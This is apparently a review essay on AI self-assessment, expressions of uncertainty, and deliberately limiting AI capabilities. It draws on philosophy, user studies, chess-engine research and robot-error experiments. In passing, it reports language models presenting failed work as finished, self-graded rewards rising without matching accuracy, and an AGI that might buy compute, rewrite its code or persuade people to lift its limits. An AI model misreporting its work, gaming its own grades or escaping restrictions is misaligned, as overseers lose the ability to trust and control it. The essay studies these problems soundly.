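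A developer can prevent this state with what Agolli calls the veto, a rule that withdraws any conclusion the agent's self-assessment rejects. Even if akrasia is always irrational, rationality may not require the veto, because the agent could also end the akrasia by keeping the conclusion and giving up the criticism. Some philosophers hold that the agent should give up the conclusion, because the warning cancels the support the code gave it. Michael Titelbaum holds that no one can be rationally mistaken about what rationality requires, so the agent should give up the criticism when the warning is misleading. Others think the agent may rationally keep both, since the code supports the conclusion and the evaluator's record supports the criticism.

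### The best defence of the veto

The strongest argument for the veto is about which policy works best, so it doesn't depend on that dispute. Agolli takes it from the philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, who herself thinks that a belief can remain justified despite a misleading warning. An agent that can't tell good warnings from misleading ones can either obey them all or ignore them all. If most warnings are right, it does better to obey. Ideally, it would ignore only the misleading ones, but to do that it would have to be sensitive to errors it had failed to notice, which Lasonen-Aarnio thinks people can't normally do.

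Agolli replies that a machine might, because one part of a language model can act on information that the model's self-assessment can't reach. He cites several experiments that suggest this. Orgad and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect wrong answers from a model's internal states. On one set of questions it had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.74 when they asked the model whether its answer was true. Kumaran and colleagues found that the probability a model assigned to its own answer predicted whether it would change that answer when given contrary advice. Jack Lindsey planted known concepts in models' internal states, and even the best models noticed them only about 20% of the time.

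Agolli also cites a 2026 study by Jiawei Wang and colleagues, in which models' stated confidence failed to guide their decisions to abstain, even when penalties made abstaining the best choice. This conflicts with the contract game, where a model's stated estimate predicted its decision very well. Some of the difference may be because the contract prompt asked for the estimate and the decision on one line.

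Agolli acknowledges that none of these experiments shows that the situation he describes exists in a current system. They concern whether a model's answers are correct, but his argument requires a signal of whether the reasoning was sound, and a lucky guess can be correct without sound reasoning. The signal would also have to remain informative after a credible warning, and the agent's self-assessment would have to lack both the signal and any record of how well it works.

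### One thousand warnings

Agolli works through an example in which such a signal exists. An agent reaches 1,000 conclusions, and an evaluator that is right nine times in ten warns against all of them. The reasoning was defective in 900 cases and sound in 100. The agent gains one point for keeping a sound conclusion, loses one for keeping an unsound one, and scores zero for dropping a conclusion.

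Without an internal signal, the agent scores 0 if it obeys every warning and 100 − 900 = −800 if it ignores them all, so the veto is clearly right. Now suppose the agent has an internal signal that is present in 95% of the sound cases and 5% of the unsound ones. If it keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, it keeps 95 sound conclusions and 45 unsound ones, and scores 95 − 45 = 50.

The self-assessment has no access to this signal, but it has other evidence, such as the result of a fallible check of the inference. It approves the 60 cases that pass the check, because the conclusion is sound in 40 of them, and rejects the other 940, because the conclusion is sound in only 60 of those.

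| Evidence present | Sound | Unsound | Self-assessment | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal and passed check | 38 | 1 | approves | keeps |
| Signal only | 57 | 44 | rejects | keeps |
| Passed check only | 2 | 19 | approves | drops |
| Neither | 3 | 836 | rejects | drops |

The self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases, but most of those are cases that the agent was going to drop anyway. The veto changes the outcome only in the 101 cases in the second row, where the agent keeps a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects. The self-assessment is wrong in 57 of these, so imposing the veto would lower the score from 50 to 38 − 1 = 37.

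This result depends on the penalty for unsound conclusions. If an unsound conclusion loses more than about 1.3 times as many points as a sound one gains, the 44 mistakes in the second row outweigh the 57 successes and the veto improves the score. The result also requires a very good signal. With a signal present in 80% of sound cases and 20% of unsound ones, the agent would keep 80 sound conclusions and 180 unsound ones and score −100, so it would do better to obey every warning. Agolli's binary signal has an AUROC of 0.95, well above the 0.85 that Orgad and colleagues' classifier reached in the example he cites.

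### Why agreement is a poor training goal

A developer might instead reward the agent whenever its conclusions and its self-assessments agree, and let training find the best way to resolve conflicts. Agolli objects that a conflict doesn't reveal which of the two is wrong. In his example, an auditing agent sees two entries with the same identifier and concludes that a company paid an invoice twice, although identifiers in this ledger aren't unique. The agent correctly assesses its conclusion as unsupported but keeps it anyway. From the outside, this looks just like the conflict over the software library, but here the agent should drop its conclusion.

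He shows the difficulty with two groups of 1,000 warned cases. In each group, 100 conclusions are sound, the self-assessment rejects all 1,000, and the agent keeps 140. Of those 140, 95 are sound in the first group and 45 in the second. Any rule based only on how often conclusions and assessments conflict would treat the two groups the same. But the veto lowers the first group's score from 50 to 0 and raises the second's from −50 to 0. If the self-assessment instead approved whatever the agent keeps, the number of correct assessments would rise from 900 to 950 in the first group and fall from 900 to 850 in the second.

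Training for agreement could therefore teach the agent to abandon good conclusions, or teach the self-assessment to approve bad ones. No study that Agolli cites trains for exactly this kind of agreement, but several show related failures of both kinds. Huang and colleagues found that models asked to review their answers without outside feedback changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Africa and Ting found that when a model's own grades determined its rewards, the grades rose without a matching gain in accuracy. Measuring agreement can also make an improvement look like a failure. If the auditing agent's self-assessment begins to detect the problem with the identifiers that it previously missed, conflicts become more frequent until the agent learns to respond.

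### Criticism as a reason to check

Agolli proposes a rule called Comparative Authority. A negative self-assessment should prompt the agent to examine a conclusion more closely, but should force the agent to withdraw it only if evidence shows that forced withdrawal helps the agent separate sound reasoning from unsound. The self-assessment should also be able to use the reliable information that guides the agent's decision to keep a conclusion, while retaining independent checks so that it can still reach a different verdict.

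In the worked example, the criticism is useful even though it is often wrong. The self-assessment rejects 101 of the conclusions that the agent keeps, and 44 of those are unsound. It approves the other 39, of which one is unsound. Suppose that the agent will report its conclusions to other investigators, on the same scale of one point gained or lost, and that each check is perfect but deducts 0.2 points. Checking the 101 rejected conclusions and reporting only the 57 sound ones yields 57 − 20.2 = 36.8 points, while reporting all 101 unchecked yields 57 − 44 = 13. Checking the 39 approved conclusions would lower the score.

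The rule lets criticism restrict the agent's actions more than its beliefs. The agent could keep its conclusion about the library, mark it as contested in its report, and postpone any irreversible action until another program or a person had checked the inference. The argument doesn't depend on whether a language model really has beliefs, because a developer must still decide how to resolve conflicts between two parts of a program.

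The most serious reply is that an agent free to keep conclusions it judges unjustified can dismiss every warning. If the evaluator finds that the agent's evidence doesn't show the library is vulnerable, the agent could reason that the library is vulnerable, so the evidence must be misleading this time. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, because the agent uses the disputed conclusion to discredit the challenge to it. Agolli answers that the agent's record of keeping good conclusions has to come from comparisons with the facts, not from the conclusions in dispute.

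That answer works only if someone has made the comparisons. Comparative Authority requires evidence before giving the veto power, but in the worked example the veto is the better policy until the agent has shown a good signal. Without one, even checking every conclusion that drew a warning loses points, since 1,000 checks use 200 points and rescue 100 sound conclusions worth 100 points in total. The agents in the studies above were also far more likely to overrate failed work than to underrate successful work. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were at least 70%, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%. The veto therefore seems the safer default for an untested agent whose false conclusions are harmful.

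To settle the matter for a particular system, a developer would need investigations in which the quality of the reasoning is known. These should include true conclusions from bad reasoning and false ones from good reasoning with misleading inputs, so that the test doesn't reward lucky guesses. The developer would then take only the warned cases that the self-assessment rejects and measure how much more often the signal is present when the reasoning was sound than when it wasn't. In Agolli's example, these cases contain 60 sound conclusions and 880 unsound ones, so if gains and losses are equal, the signal has to be more than 880/60, or about 14.7, times as likely in a sound case. It is present in 57 of the 60 sound cases (95%) and 44 of the 880 unsound ones (5%), so it is 19 times as likely.

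The developer should also change the signal directly and see whether this changes which conclusions the agent keeps without changing its self-assessment. If the self-assessment changes too, it already has access to the signal, and the case against the veto loses its main premise. Finally, Agolli would compare the veto, training for agreement, and a self-assessment that can use the signal, on investigations not used in training. Because a model may learn to report approval even when it can still find the error, the developer should ask it about the same reasoning in more than one way.

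## What people do when a machine says it is unsure

An agent's doubt, however accurate, helps a user only if it changes what the user does. Chatbots usually express doubt by putting a hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but…", before the answer. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hedges stop people from accepting wrong answers, and later experiments build on it.

### A search engine that hedged at random

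The researchers recruited 404 people in the United States to answer eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people couldn't answer unaided. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight questions. One of these three groups saw no hedges. In the second, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and in the third, half began with an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". Everyone could search the web. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was right.

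| | No AI | AI, no hedges | Impersonal hedges | First-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Answered correctly when the AI was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 88.7% | 90.2% |
| Answered correctly when the AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 40.1% | 47.8% |
| Wish to use the system (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 3.36 | 2.91 |

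In a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between questions, first-person hedges significantly lowered agreement with the AI and raised accuracy compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges had weaker, nonsignificant effects. The improvement in accuracy came from questions the AI got wrong, though people without AI still did much better on those.

The wording may have mattered because it suggested different reasons for the doubt. About 21% of people who saw first-person hedges blamed the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones. The second group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question, which are weaker reasons to distrust the system.

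Hedging on some answers also seems to have affected how people treated the rest, perhaps by making them more careful throughout. In the first-person group, people's accuracy was about 76% on hedged answers and 74% on unhedged ones, which is not a significant difference. Both were well above the 64% accuracy in the group that saw no hedges. People in the first-person group reported searching the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others.

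First-person hedges hardly changed how people rated the system's ability and honesty (3.86 out of 5, compared with 3.90 without hedges). They made people want to use the system less, even though they helped people answer correctly.

### Hedges in a joint puzzle

A web search can settle a medical question, but it can't show which object another person has in mind. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studies a puzzle in which a person sees a target pattern and tells an AI which of 24 pieces to place. The AI sees the pieces but not the pattern. If the person asks for "the pink spiral piece" and there are two, the AI has to guess or ask.

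The researchers showed recordings of these exchanges to 210 people, who took the place of the person giving instructions. For each move, they chose whether to accept it, undo it, ask the AI to explain, or give a clearer instruction. Only about 36% of the moves were right. Each participant saw one version of the AI's messages:

| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
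| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, with hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, with hedges based on the AI's own doubt | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

With the original messages, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. A precise description helped because people could compare it with what they had asked for. For the third version, the researchers, who knew the correct pieces, added hedges to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. People then judged the moves about as well as those who could see the board.

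No working system has that knowledge. In the fourth version, the AI hedged whenever its stated probabilities were spread widely enough over the pieces. These hedges were a poor guide to errors, since 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves. Acceptance fell from 87% to 49% when the AI hedged on a right move, and from 57% to 41% when it hedged on a wrong one. Acceptance did not differ statistically significantly between this version and the plain description, so the evidence that these hedges do harm is weaker than the evidence that they fail to help.

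The study also measured only intentions. Participants weren't working with the AI, and undoing a right move cost them nothing.

### Why the same phrase helps in one study and not in another

A third experiment makes hedging look like a mistake. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people rate their belief in a claim from 0 to 100, read an AI's answer, and rate it again. Some claims were factual and others were opinions. The answers were hedged, neutral or emphatic ("undoubtedly"), and contained either one fact and one citation or several of each plus statistics.

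Beliefs moved towards the AI's position by an average of 10.6 points after hedged answers, 15.6 after neutral ones and 13.2 after emphatic ones. Detailed answers moved beliefs further than brief ones, and this effect did not differ significantly by tone. Of the 1,407 cases in which people moved away from the AI's position, 553 followed a hedged answer, compared with 429 for neutral and 425 for emphatic answers. The AI was always right on the factual claims, so any influence it lost there by hedging left people's beliefs less accurate.

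| Experiment | How often the AI was right | Where the hedges were | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges | 50% | Half the answers, at random | People accepted fewer wrong answers and about as many right ones |
| Poelitz and colleagues, hedges placed by the researchers | 36% | Wrong moves only | People accepted far fewer wrong moves and slightly fewer right ones |
| Poelitz and colleagues, hedges based on the AI's doubt | 36% | Nearly unrelated to errors | People tended to accept fewer moves of both kinds |
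| Wu and colleagues, factual claims | 100% | A third of the answers | Hedges made right answers less persuasive |

The medical experiment differs from the others because accuracy rose even though its hedges were random. Poelitz and colleagues describe it as a case where hedging lowered acceptance without improving accuracy. Their description fits the comparison between hedged and unhedged answers within each group, but not the comparison between groups, where first-person hedges raised accuracy by about nine points.

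What people do after rejecting an answer could explain the pattern. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 60 of them right. A user accepts 90% of the unhedged answers and 40% of the hedged ones, and replaces the rest with her own. The numbers in this table are invented. The last two columns show how many of her final answers are right, depending on how often her own answers are right.

| Invented case | Right answers accepted, of 60 | Wrong answers accepted, of 40 | Final score if her own answers are right 80% of the time | Final score if they are right 20% of the time |
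|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 54 | 36 | 62 | 56 |
| Hedge on all 100 answers | 24 | 16 | 72 | 36 |
| Hedge on 40 answers at random | 42 | 28 | 66 | 48 |
| Hedge on 30 wrong and 10 right answers | 49 | 21 | 73 | 55 |

Hedging every answer reduces a user's acceptance of right and wrong answers by the same proportion. Selective hedges, which track errors, lead her to reject five right answers and 15 wrong ones that she would otherwise have accepted. With 40 hedges, she accepts 70 answers whether the hedges are random or selective, so counting only accepted answers wouldn't distinguish the two in an experiment.

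When a hedge leads her to reject an answer, her own chance of being right replaces the AI's. If she is right 80% of the time, even a uniform hedge helps, although she has to answer 60 questions herself instead of 10. The medical experiment was similar. People without AI were right 74% of the time and the AI was right half the time, so almost anything that sent them to another source would have helped. The yes-or-no format also helped, because anyone who rejects a wrong "yes" is left with the right answer. In the belief experiment, the AI was always right on the factual claims, so nobody could improve on its answers.

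Feedback could change the results, because people who see that hedged answers tend to be wrong can learn to act on the hedges. Participants in the belief experiment received no feedback, and those in the medical experiment learned only at the end that some answers might have been wrong. The experiments therefore cannot show how people would respond to hedges they had learned to trust or ignore.

### Percentages, labels and sentences

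A designer could show a number instead of a hedging phrase. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of indicating confidence among 5,151 American users of AI. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. It appeared with a high or low confidence label, a figure of 85% or 30%, a sentence about whether sources agreed, source icons alone, or no indicator.

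People rated the accuracy of answers marked high confidence at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those marked low confidence at 3.62. That difference is small, but it is about as large as the difference in ratings between right and wrong answers, even though the markings were unrelated to correctness. People did not react detectably more strongly to 85% versus 30% than to "high" versus "low". Labels produced slightly more trust than percentages on average, but more trust does not make labels better.

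Most of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages because they seemed exact. But the interviewees disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or came from the cited source. One person thought high confidence meant that the AI had already double-checked the answer and she didn't need to, so a well-calibrated percentage could mislead her more than a vague warning would.

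How much people rely on an answer also depends on the exact phrase that introduces it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), by Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues, reports that people relied on answers 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 88% after "I'm sure it's". It is surprising that "pretty sure" led to less reliance than "fairly sure", but the rates are probably noisy, since all of them are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. The first-person hedges in the medical experiment had a much smaller effect, perhaps because a full explanation with links to sources followed each one.

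These experiments gave people a single screenshot or a short series of answers. The supervisors who saw a robot's competence report made many decisions about the same robot and lost points for bad ones, so they had more reason to pay attention to the report.

### When people and machines fail on the same cases

In the last column of the invented table, the user's own answers are right only 20% of the time, and even the selective hedge leaves her slightly worse off. She can benefit from a warning only if she can do better than the machine on the cases it flags. Researchers call errors complementary when people and machines tend to fail on different cases.

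In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 100 people ten hard visual puzzles, in which they had to work out the missing panel of a pattern. People working alone solved 24.6%. The rest saw answers from an AI that was right on six of the ten, and solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, depending on what else they saw. Those who also saw the AI's probability for each option did best, but not significantly better than those who saw only its answer. When the AI was wrong, they found the right answer 37.5% of the time.

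The probabilities did contain useful information. Cohen and colleagues later calculated how a program would have scored on the same puzzles if it had accepted the AI's answer whenever the top probability was far enough ahead of the second, and otherwise kept the person's answer. It would have scored 69.5%, nine points more than the people who saw the probabilities. Those people seem to have had trouble judging when a lead was large enough to trust, though the program's rule was devised after the fact and may do less well on new puzzles.

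On logic questions from an American law school admission test, probabilities again made no significant difference. People scored 47.0% with them and 48.5% with the AI's answer alone. A written explanation from the AI raised the score to 72.5%, above the AI's own 60%. Readers can follow a written argument and notice where it goes wrong, but a probability gives them only a reason to be careful, with nothing specific to check. Even so, people with explanations corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors. In the visual puzzles, where a verbal explanation is harder to check against the picture, they corrected only 16.2%.

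Poelitz and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues in which people followed an AI's advice more often when it showed high confidence. Their decisions were no better, because they also struggled with the cases where the AI was unsure. In such cases, a warning would be more useful if the question then went to someone with different knowledge. In the medical experiment, by contrast, people without AI were right on 65% of the questions that the AI got wrong, so people using the AI could benefit from doubting it.

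### What people see for themselves

Poelitz and colleagues report that Rechkemmer and Yin found in 2022 that a model's stated confidence affected whether people believed its answers were right, but its observed accuracy had a stronger effect on whether they accepted them. If a program's hedges are honest but its answers are usually right, users may learn to ignore the hedges, including those on wrong answers.

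Warren and colleagues found a large effect of this kind after a single answer. Once they told participants whether the chatbot had been right, trust depended mainly on whether the answer was correct and no longer differed between kinds of indicator. People shown a high-confidence answer lost more trust on average than those shown a low-confidence one (0.57 points out of 5, compared with 0.41). Confident mistakes probably explain part of the difference, but trust had also started higher when the chatbot seemed confident, so it had further to fall.

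Hedges lose usefulness mainly where people later find out whether the answer was right. Someone who asks how often to water a plant will eventually see whether it survives, but someone who asks about a drug interaction may never learn that the answer was wrong, so the stated confidence may be their only warning.

### The pressure towards confident answers

Developers have reasons to leave doubt out of an agent's answers. According to Poelitz and colleagues, *Relying on the Unreliable* argues that training on human ratings can penalise hedges. Such training may also make agents less willing to stop and ask. The behaviour of recent models is consistent with this. In tests on the puzzle, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of the instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%, and all three hedged less than 1% of the time. The language model that Wu and colleagues used to generate answers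 for their experiment left out words like "might" and "possibly" unless told to include them, and answers in this default tone changed people's beliefs the most. These results do not prove that training on ratings is the cause, because a model could also pick up a confident tone from the text it learned from.

The commercial pressure is easier to see in the medical experiment. First-person hedges did the most to help people answer accurately, but also made them less keen to use the system. Impersonal hedges did not make people less keen, but had no significant effect on accuracy. A company that chose between the versions by how much people wanted to use them would pick impersonal hedges or none.

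In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health or medical advice, 77% about legal matters, and 59% about everyday questions. One interviewee said of a confident answer that turned out wrong, "I'll be very mad." But asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common ways of checking an answer. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that people want to be told when a chatbot is unsure than that they would choose a product because it tells them.

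Better-placed hedges might reduce trust less. Kim and colleagues cite a 2023 study of a music recommender by Radensky and colleagues, in which accurate confidence signals increased trust the most without encouraging over-reliance. Their own search engine hedged half its answers at random, which would annoy many users, and people used it for only about 20 minutes. Microsoft, which sells AI products, lists first-person hedges in its design guidance as a way to reduce over-reliance, but warns that such measures can backfire and tells designers to test them with users. A useful test would have to last long enough for users to discover whether the hedges were accurate. It would also have to measure both how many wrong answers users accepted and how many users came back.

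## Machines given human-like limits

Some designers would limit a machine's abilities directly, whereas a hedge only changes how people treat its answers. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, call a machine artificially stupid at a task if its designers have deliberately limited it to a person's ability at it. They recommend such limits for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could handle as wide a range of problems as a person can.

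The idea of giving machines human-like limits comes from chatbots and video games. In 1950 Alan Turing pointed out that a computer meant to pass for a human would have to get some sums wrong on purpose. The chatbot Eugene Goostman convinced 33% of the judges in one contest that it was human. It was presented as a 13-year-old Ukrainian who spoke poor English, so the judges forgave its mistakes. Game designers often make computer-controlled enemies miss their first shot to show the player where the attack is coming from.

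Giving a machine human-like limits could be useful for three reasons. A weaker machine may do less harm, people may find it easier to predict a machine that makes mistakes like theirs, and they may like a fallible partner more. The evidence for each comes from different research, and a limit that achieves one aim can fail at the others.

### Limits on memory, speed and computing power

Trazzi and Yampolskiy start from estimates of what the brain can do and suggest limits for a machine.

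| Resource | Human brain | Suggested limit for an AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term storage | At most 10¹⁵ bits, at one bit per connection between neurons | About 10 megabytes; more than 10 gigabytes is unsafe |
| Working memory | About seven items | Two or three pointers to stored items |
| Processing a complex image | Up to 0.1 seconds | A built-in delay of about the same length |
| Making a choice | Takes longer when the options are more open | A delay that grows in the same way |
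| Operations per second | At most 10¹⁷ | No separate figure |

The delay for choices follows Hick's law, a finding from psychology that decision time rises linearly with entropy, a measure of how uncertain a choice is. A choice between two equally likely options has one bit of entropy, and a choice among eight has three. If the designers set the delay at 0.2 seconds per bit, the machine would take 0.2 seconds to choose between two options and 0.6 seconds to choose among eight.

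The storage limit is far below the brain's capacity because a machine might store knowledge more compactly. Trazzi and Yampolskiy took the lower figure from Turing's estimate of what a machine would need to imitate a person in conversation. They chose the upper figure because a compressed copy of English Wikipedia is about 12 gigabytes, and a machine with all of it permanently in memory would know far more than any person. The figures are rough, partly because the paper uses the same abbreviations for bits and bytes, which differ by a factor of eight. Turing was counting bits, so his estimate comes to 1.25 megabytes rather than 10. The paper also puts the cost of matching the brain's storage at $50,000, but at the rate it quotes, five cents a gigabyte, 10¹⁵ bits would cost $6,250.

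A larger problem is that these quantities are poor measures of ability. Qwen3.5-9B, the small model that completed 42% of one set of terminal tasks, has about nine billion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they take up about nine gigabytes, so a working software agent fits under the "unsafe" line. That is 900 times more than a cap of 10 megabytes would allow. The suggested range therefore includes both machines that could hardly hold a conversation and machines that can write programs, and the brain figures don't show where human ability falls within it.

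Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledge the same difficulty with computing power. The brain evolved for particular tasks and may do them inefficiently, so a machine with better algorithms could outperform a person while doing fewer operations per second. They also decline to set a limit on clock speed. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles per second. But the brain does far more at once, so a chip slowed to the speed of a neuron might not be able to think in real time.

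### Whether a weaker machine is safer

Capability limits are attractive because they don't depend on the machine's goals. A machine that is unsure of its goals defers only while it remains unsure, but one that can't carry out a dangerous plan is harmless in that respect even if it is certain of the wrong goal.

But a machine limited to human speed could still reason much better than any person, as Trazzi and Yampolskiy note. A speed limit also applies to each machine separately, so an owner who wants more work done can run a thousand copies. Limiting speed can even make accidents worse, since a household robot with human reaction times is less able to catch a wine glass it has just knocked over.

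The limits also have to stay in place. An AGI might buy computing power online or rewrite its own code, so Trazzi and Yampolskiy would forbid it to change its code and would encrypt the code to make changes harder. They don't expect it to talk people into lifting the restrictions, because it would be no cleverer than a human. This is one of the weaker steps in the argument, since people of ordinary intelligence often talk each other into bad decisions, and the machine would need to succeed only once. Trazzi and Yampolskiy concede that a ban on self-improvement may conflict with keeping the machine open to correction, and that general intelligence may be impossible under such tight limits.

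They also suggest building in human cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. They list 14 and give a hoped-for benefit for each, but report no experiments. The planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long tasks take, would supposedly cause the machine to bungle any attempt to seize power. Confirmation bias would keep it finding reasons to believe that helping people is worthwhile. Status quo bias would make it prefer leaving things as they are, and authority bias would steer it towards conventional opinions.

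Each of these biases could also do harm. Language models already overrate their chances on programming tasks, so they report failed work as finished. An agent with a planning fallacy would probably start more projects that it couldn't complete safely and ask for help less often. Confirmation bias protects whatever the machine believed first, so a robot that wrongly thought its user wanted a bare table would be harder to correct. A robot with a strong status quo bias might leave a candle burning next to a napkin, and one with authority bias might obey anyone who sounded official. Trazzi and Yampolskiy warn that some of the biases lead to irrational behaviour and need careful handling. But if a designer could ensure that confirmation bias protected only good values, they would already know how to give a machine good values and wouldn't need the bias.

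### Chess engines that adapt to a weaker partner

Copying human error also requires knowing how people err. In *Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2020) argue that a full description of human limits would be as hard to produce as a machine that passes the Turing test, because it would have to include which questions people can answer and what they say when they can't. They ask researchers to collect standardised data on human limits, which didn't exist at the time.

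Chess is an exception, because websites have recorded millions of games by players of known strength. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) used Maia, an engine that learned to imitate human players from such games. They mostly used a version that plays like someone in roughly the bottom fifth of players on an online chess site. They paired it with much stronger engines to find out which made the best partner.

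Two teams played each other, each with a strong engine and a copy of Maia. In one version of the game, a coin toss before every move decided which teammate would make it, and the two couldn't consult. In the other, called hand and brain, the strong engine named a type of piece, such as a knight, and Maia chose the move. One team's strong engine was always Leela, which plays at a superhuman level. The other team had one of three engines adapted to Maia:

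- A look-ahead engine used models of the players to estimate how each option would turn out once Maia had a part in the play.
- A search engine explored future positions using only Maia's own judgement of them.
- A retrained engine started as Leela and learned from games played by mixed teams.

All three were better partners than Leela. Counting a draw as half a win, the look-ahead engine's team scored 66% in the coin-toss game, and the search engine's team scored 60% in hand and brain. Both engines were much weaker than Leela in ordinary chess without partners, where the look-ahead engine scored 14% against it and the search engine about 0.5%.

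The adapted engines succeeded because they took account of what Maia would do, and artificial stupidity alone was not enough. Hamade and colleagues tried matching the partner's ability in the simplest way, by replacing the strong engine with a second Maia that had exactly its partner's strength and style. This did not reproduce the adapted engines' success. In a separate hand-and-brain test, a single Maia that chose all its own moves, with no partner to name the piece, scored only 40% against the team of Leela and Maia.

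In the coin-toss game, each move by the look-ahead engine lowered its team's chance of winning by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela. Each move by the Maia on the engine's team lowered it by 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for the Maia on Leela's team. The engine's own moves were therefore 0.21 points worse than Leela's on average, but its Maia's moves were 0.84 points better than those of Leela's Maia.

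Some of that gain came from setting traps for the opposing Maia, which has little to do with being a good partner. In hand and brain, the search engine made its own Maia play slightly worse moves than it would have chosen alone, and won by inducing errors on the other side. A cooperative task with no opponent would have been a cleaner test of compatibility.

The benefit also depended on the kind of mistakes the partner made. Hamade and colleagues weakened Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, until it played at Maia's level. Engines trained with one of these two partners lost when paired with the other. Equally weak players can make quite different mistakes, so a memory cap that lowered a machine's scores to human level wouldn't give it human errors. Differences between individual people mattered less. With models of 23 real players as partners, a look-ahead engine that relied only on the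 generic Maia of similar strength scored a median of 53.3% and was clearly ahead with 18 of them.

These games are indirect evidence for the claim that people can anticipate a machine that errs as they do. The strong engine predicted the weak one, but Maia never tried to predict its partner, and no human took part. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), people did play in hand-and-brain teams with Maia, but they all had the same engine partner, and the study examined when people switch between the two roles. A test with people would also need to measure the person, the machine and the team, as *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) recommends. This review of chess research distinguishes a machine that improves a person's play from a team that outperforms both the person and the machine. Hamade and colleagues found the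 better helper for a weak player, but they did not show that the pair plays better than Leela would alone, and it almost certainly doesn't.

Human-like errors are also a drawback when a person is supposed to check the machine's work. If the machine overlooked the same things as its user, the user could easily anticipate its behavior but would have trouble correcting its mistakes.

### Liking a robot that makes mistakes

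The "pratfall effect" is the psychological finding that a highly competent person becomes more likeable after a blunder. In *To err is robot*, Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues (2017) looked for the same effect with NAO, a small humanoid robot. The robot interviewed 45 people and then gave them Lego building tasks. It behaved correctly with 24 of them and made eight planned errors with the other 21. For example, it interrupted an answer, repeated the word "yellow" as if stuck, told the person to throw three blocks on the floor, and failed to close its hand on an object.

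| Rating from 1 to 5 | Faulty robot | Correct robot | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeability | 4.30 | 3.93 | 0.044 |
| Human likeness | 1.97 | 2.33 | 0.109 |
| Perceived intelligence | 3.33 | 3.23 | 0.723 |

People liked the faulty robot more. The result is fragile, because the researchers tested three ratings, and a standard correction for that would require a p-value below about 0.017. It is also doubtful that errors made the robot likeable by making it seem more human, because its rating for human likeness was lower, though not significantly so. Perhaps the errors were funny, since laughter was a typical reaction. *Exploring Teens as Robot Operators, Users and Witnesses in the Wild* describes a similar scene, in which a teenager operating a robot accidentally made it repeat "wow" four times and everyone present laughed.

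Later accounts mostly repeat the 2017 result without retesting it. *Working with roubles and failures in conversation between humans and robots*, a workshop report, restates it. *10 Years of Human-NAO Interaction Research* cites it as evidence for a pratfall effect in robots, but adds that some users come to see an erring robot as faulty and limited.

Mirnig and colleagues didn't measure trust, and the earlier experiments they review suggest that trust and liking can move in opposite directions. In a 2016 study by Ragni and colleagues, people competed against a robot in reasoning and memory tasks. They enjoyed the competition more when the robot made errors, but they rated the robot less competent and less reliable, and their own performance was worse. Salem and colleagues found in 2015 that people considered a robot more trustworthy when it behaved correctly.

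Compliance, or doing what the robot says, can differ from both. In a 2014 study by Robinette and colleagues, a robot guided people out of a simulated emergency. After it made an error, their attitude towards it worsened significantly, but they were no less willing to follow it the next time. A designer who measured only attitudes would have wrongly concluded that the error had made people more careful about following the robot in a real fire.

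The robot's errors in the Lego study had no serious consequences, but people are less forgiving when they need a job done. *Human–Robot Interaction Strategy of Service Robot with Insufficient Capability in Self-Service Shop* gives several examples. A restaurant withdrew Flippy, a burger-flipping robot, because it was too slow. Fabio, a grocery shop's robot, failed because it couldn't fully understand customers' questions. A hotel stopped using Churi, an assistant that interrupted guests' conversations and mixed up their orders.

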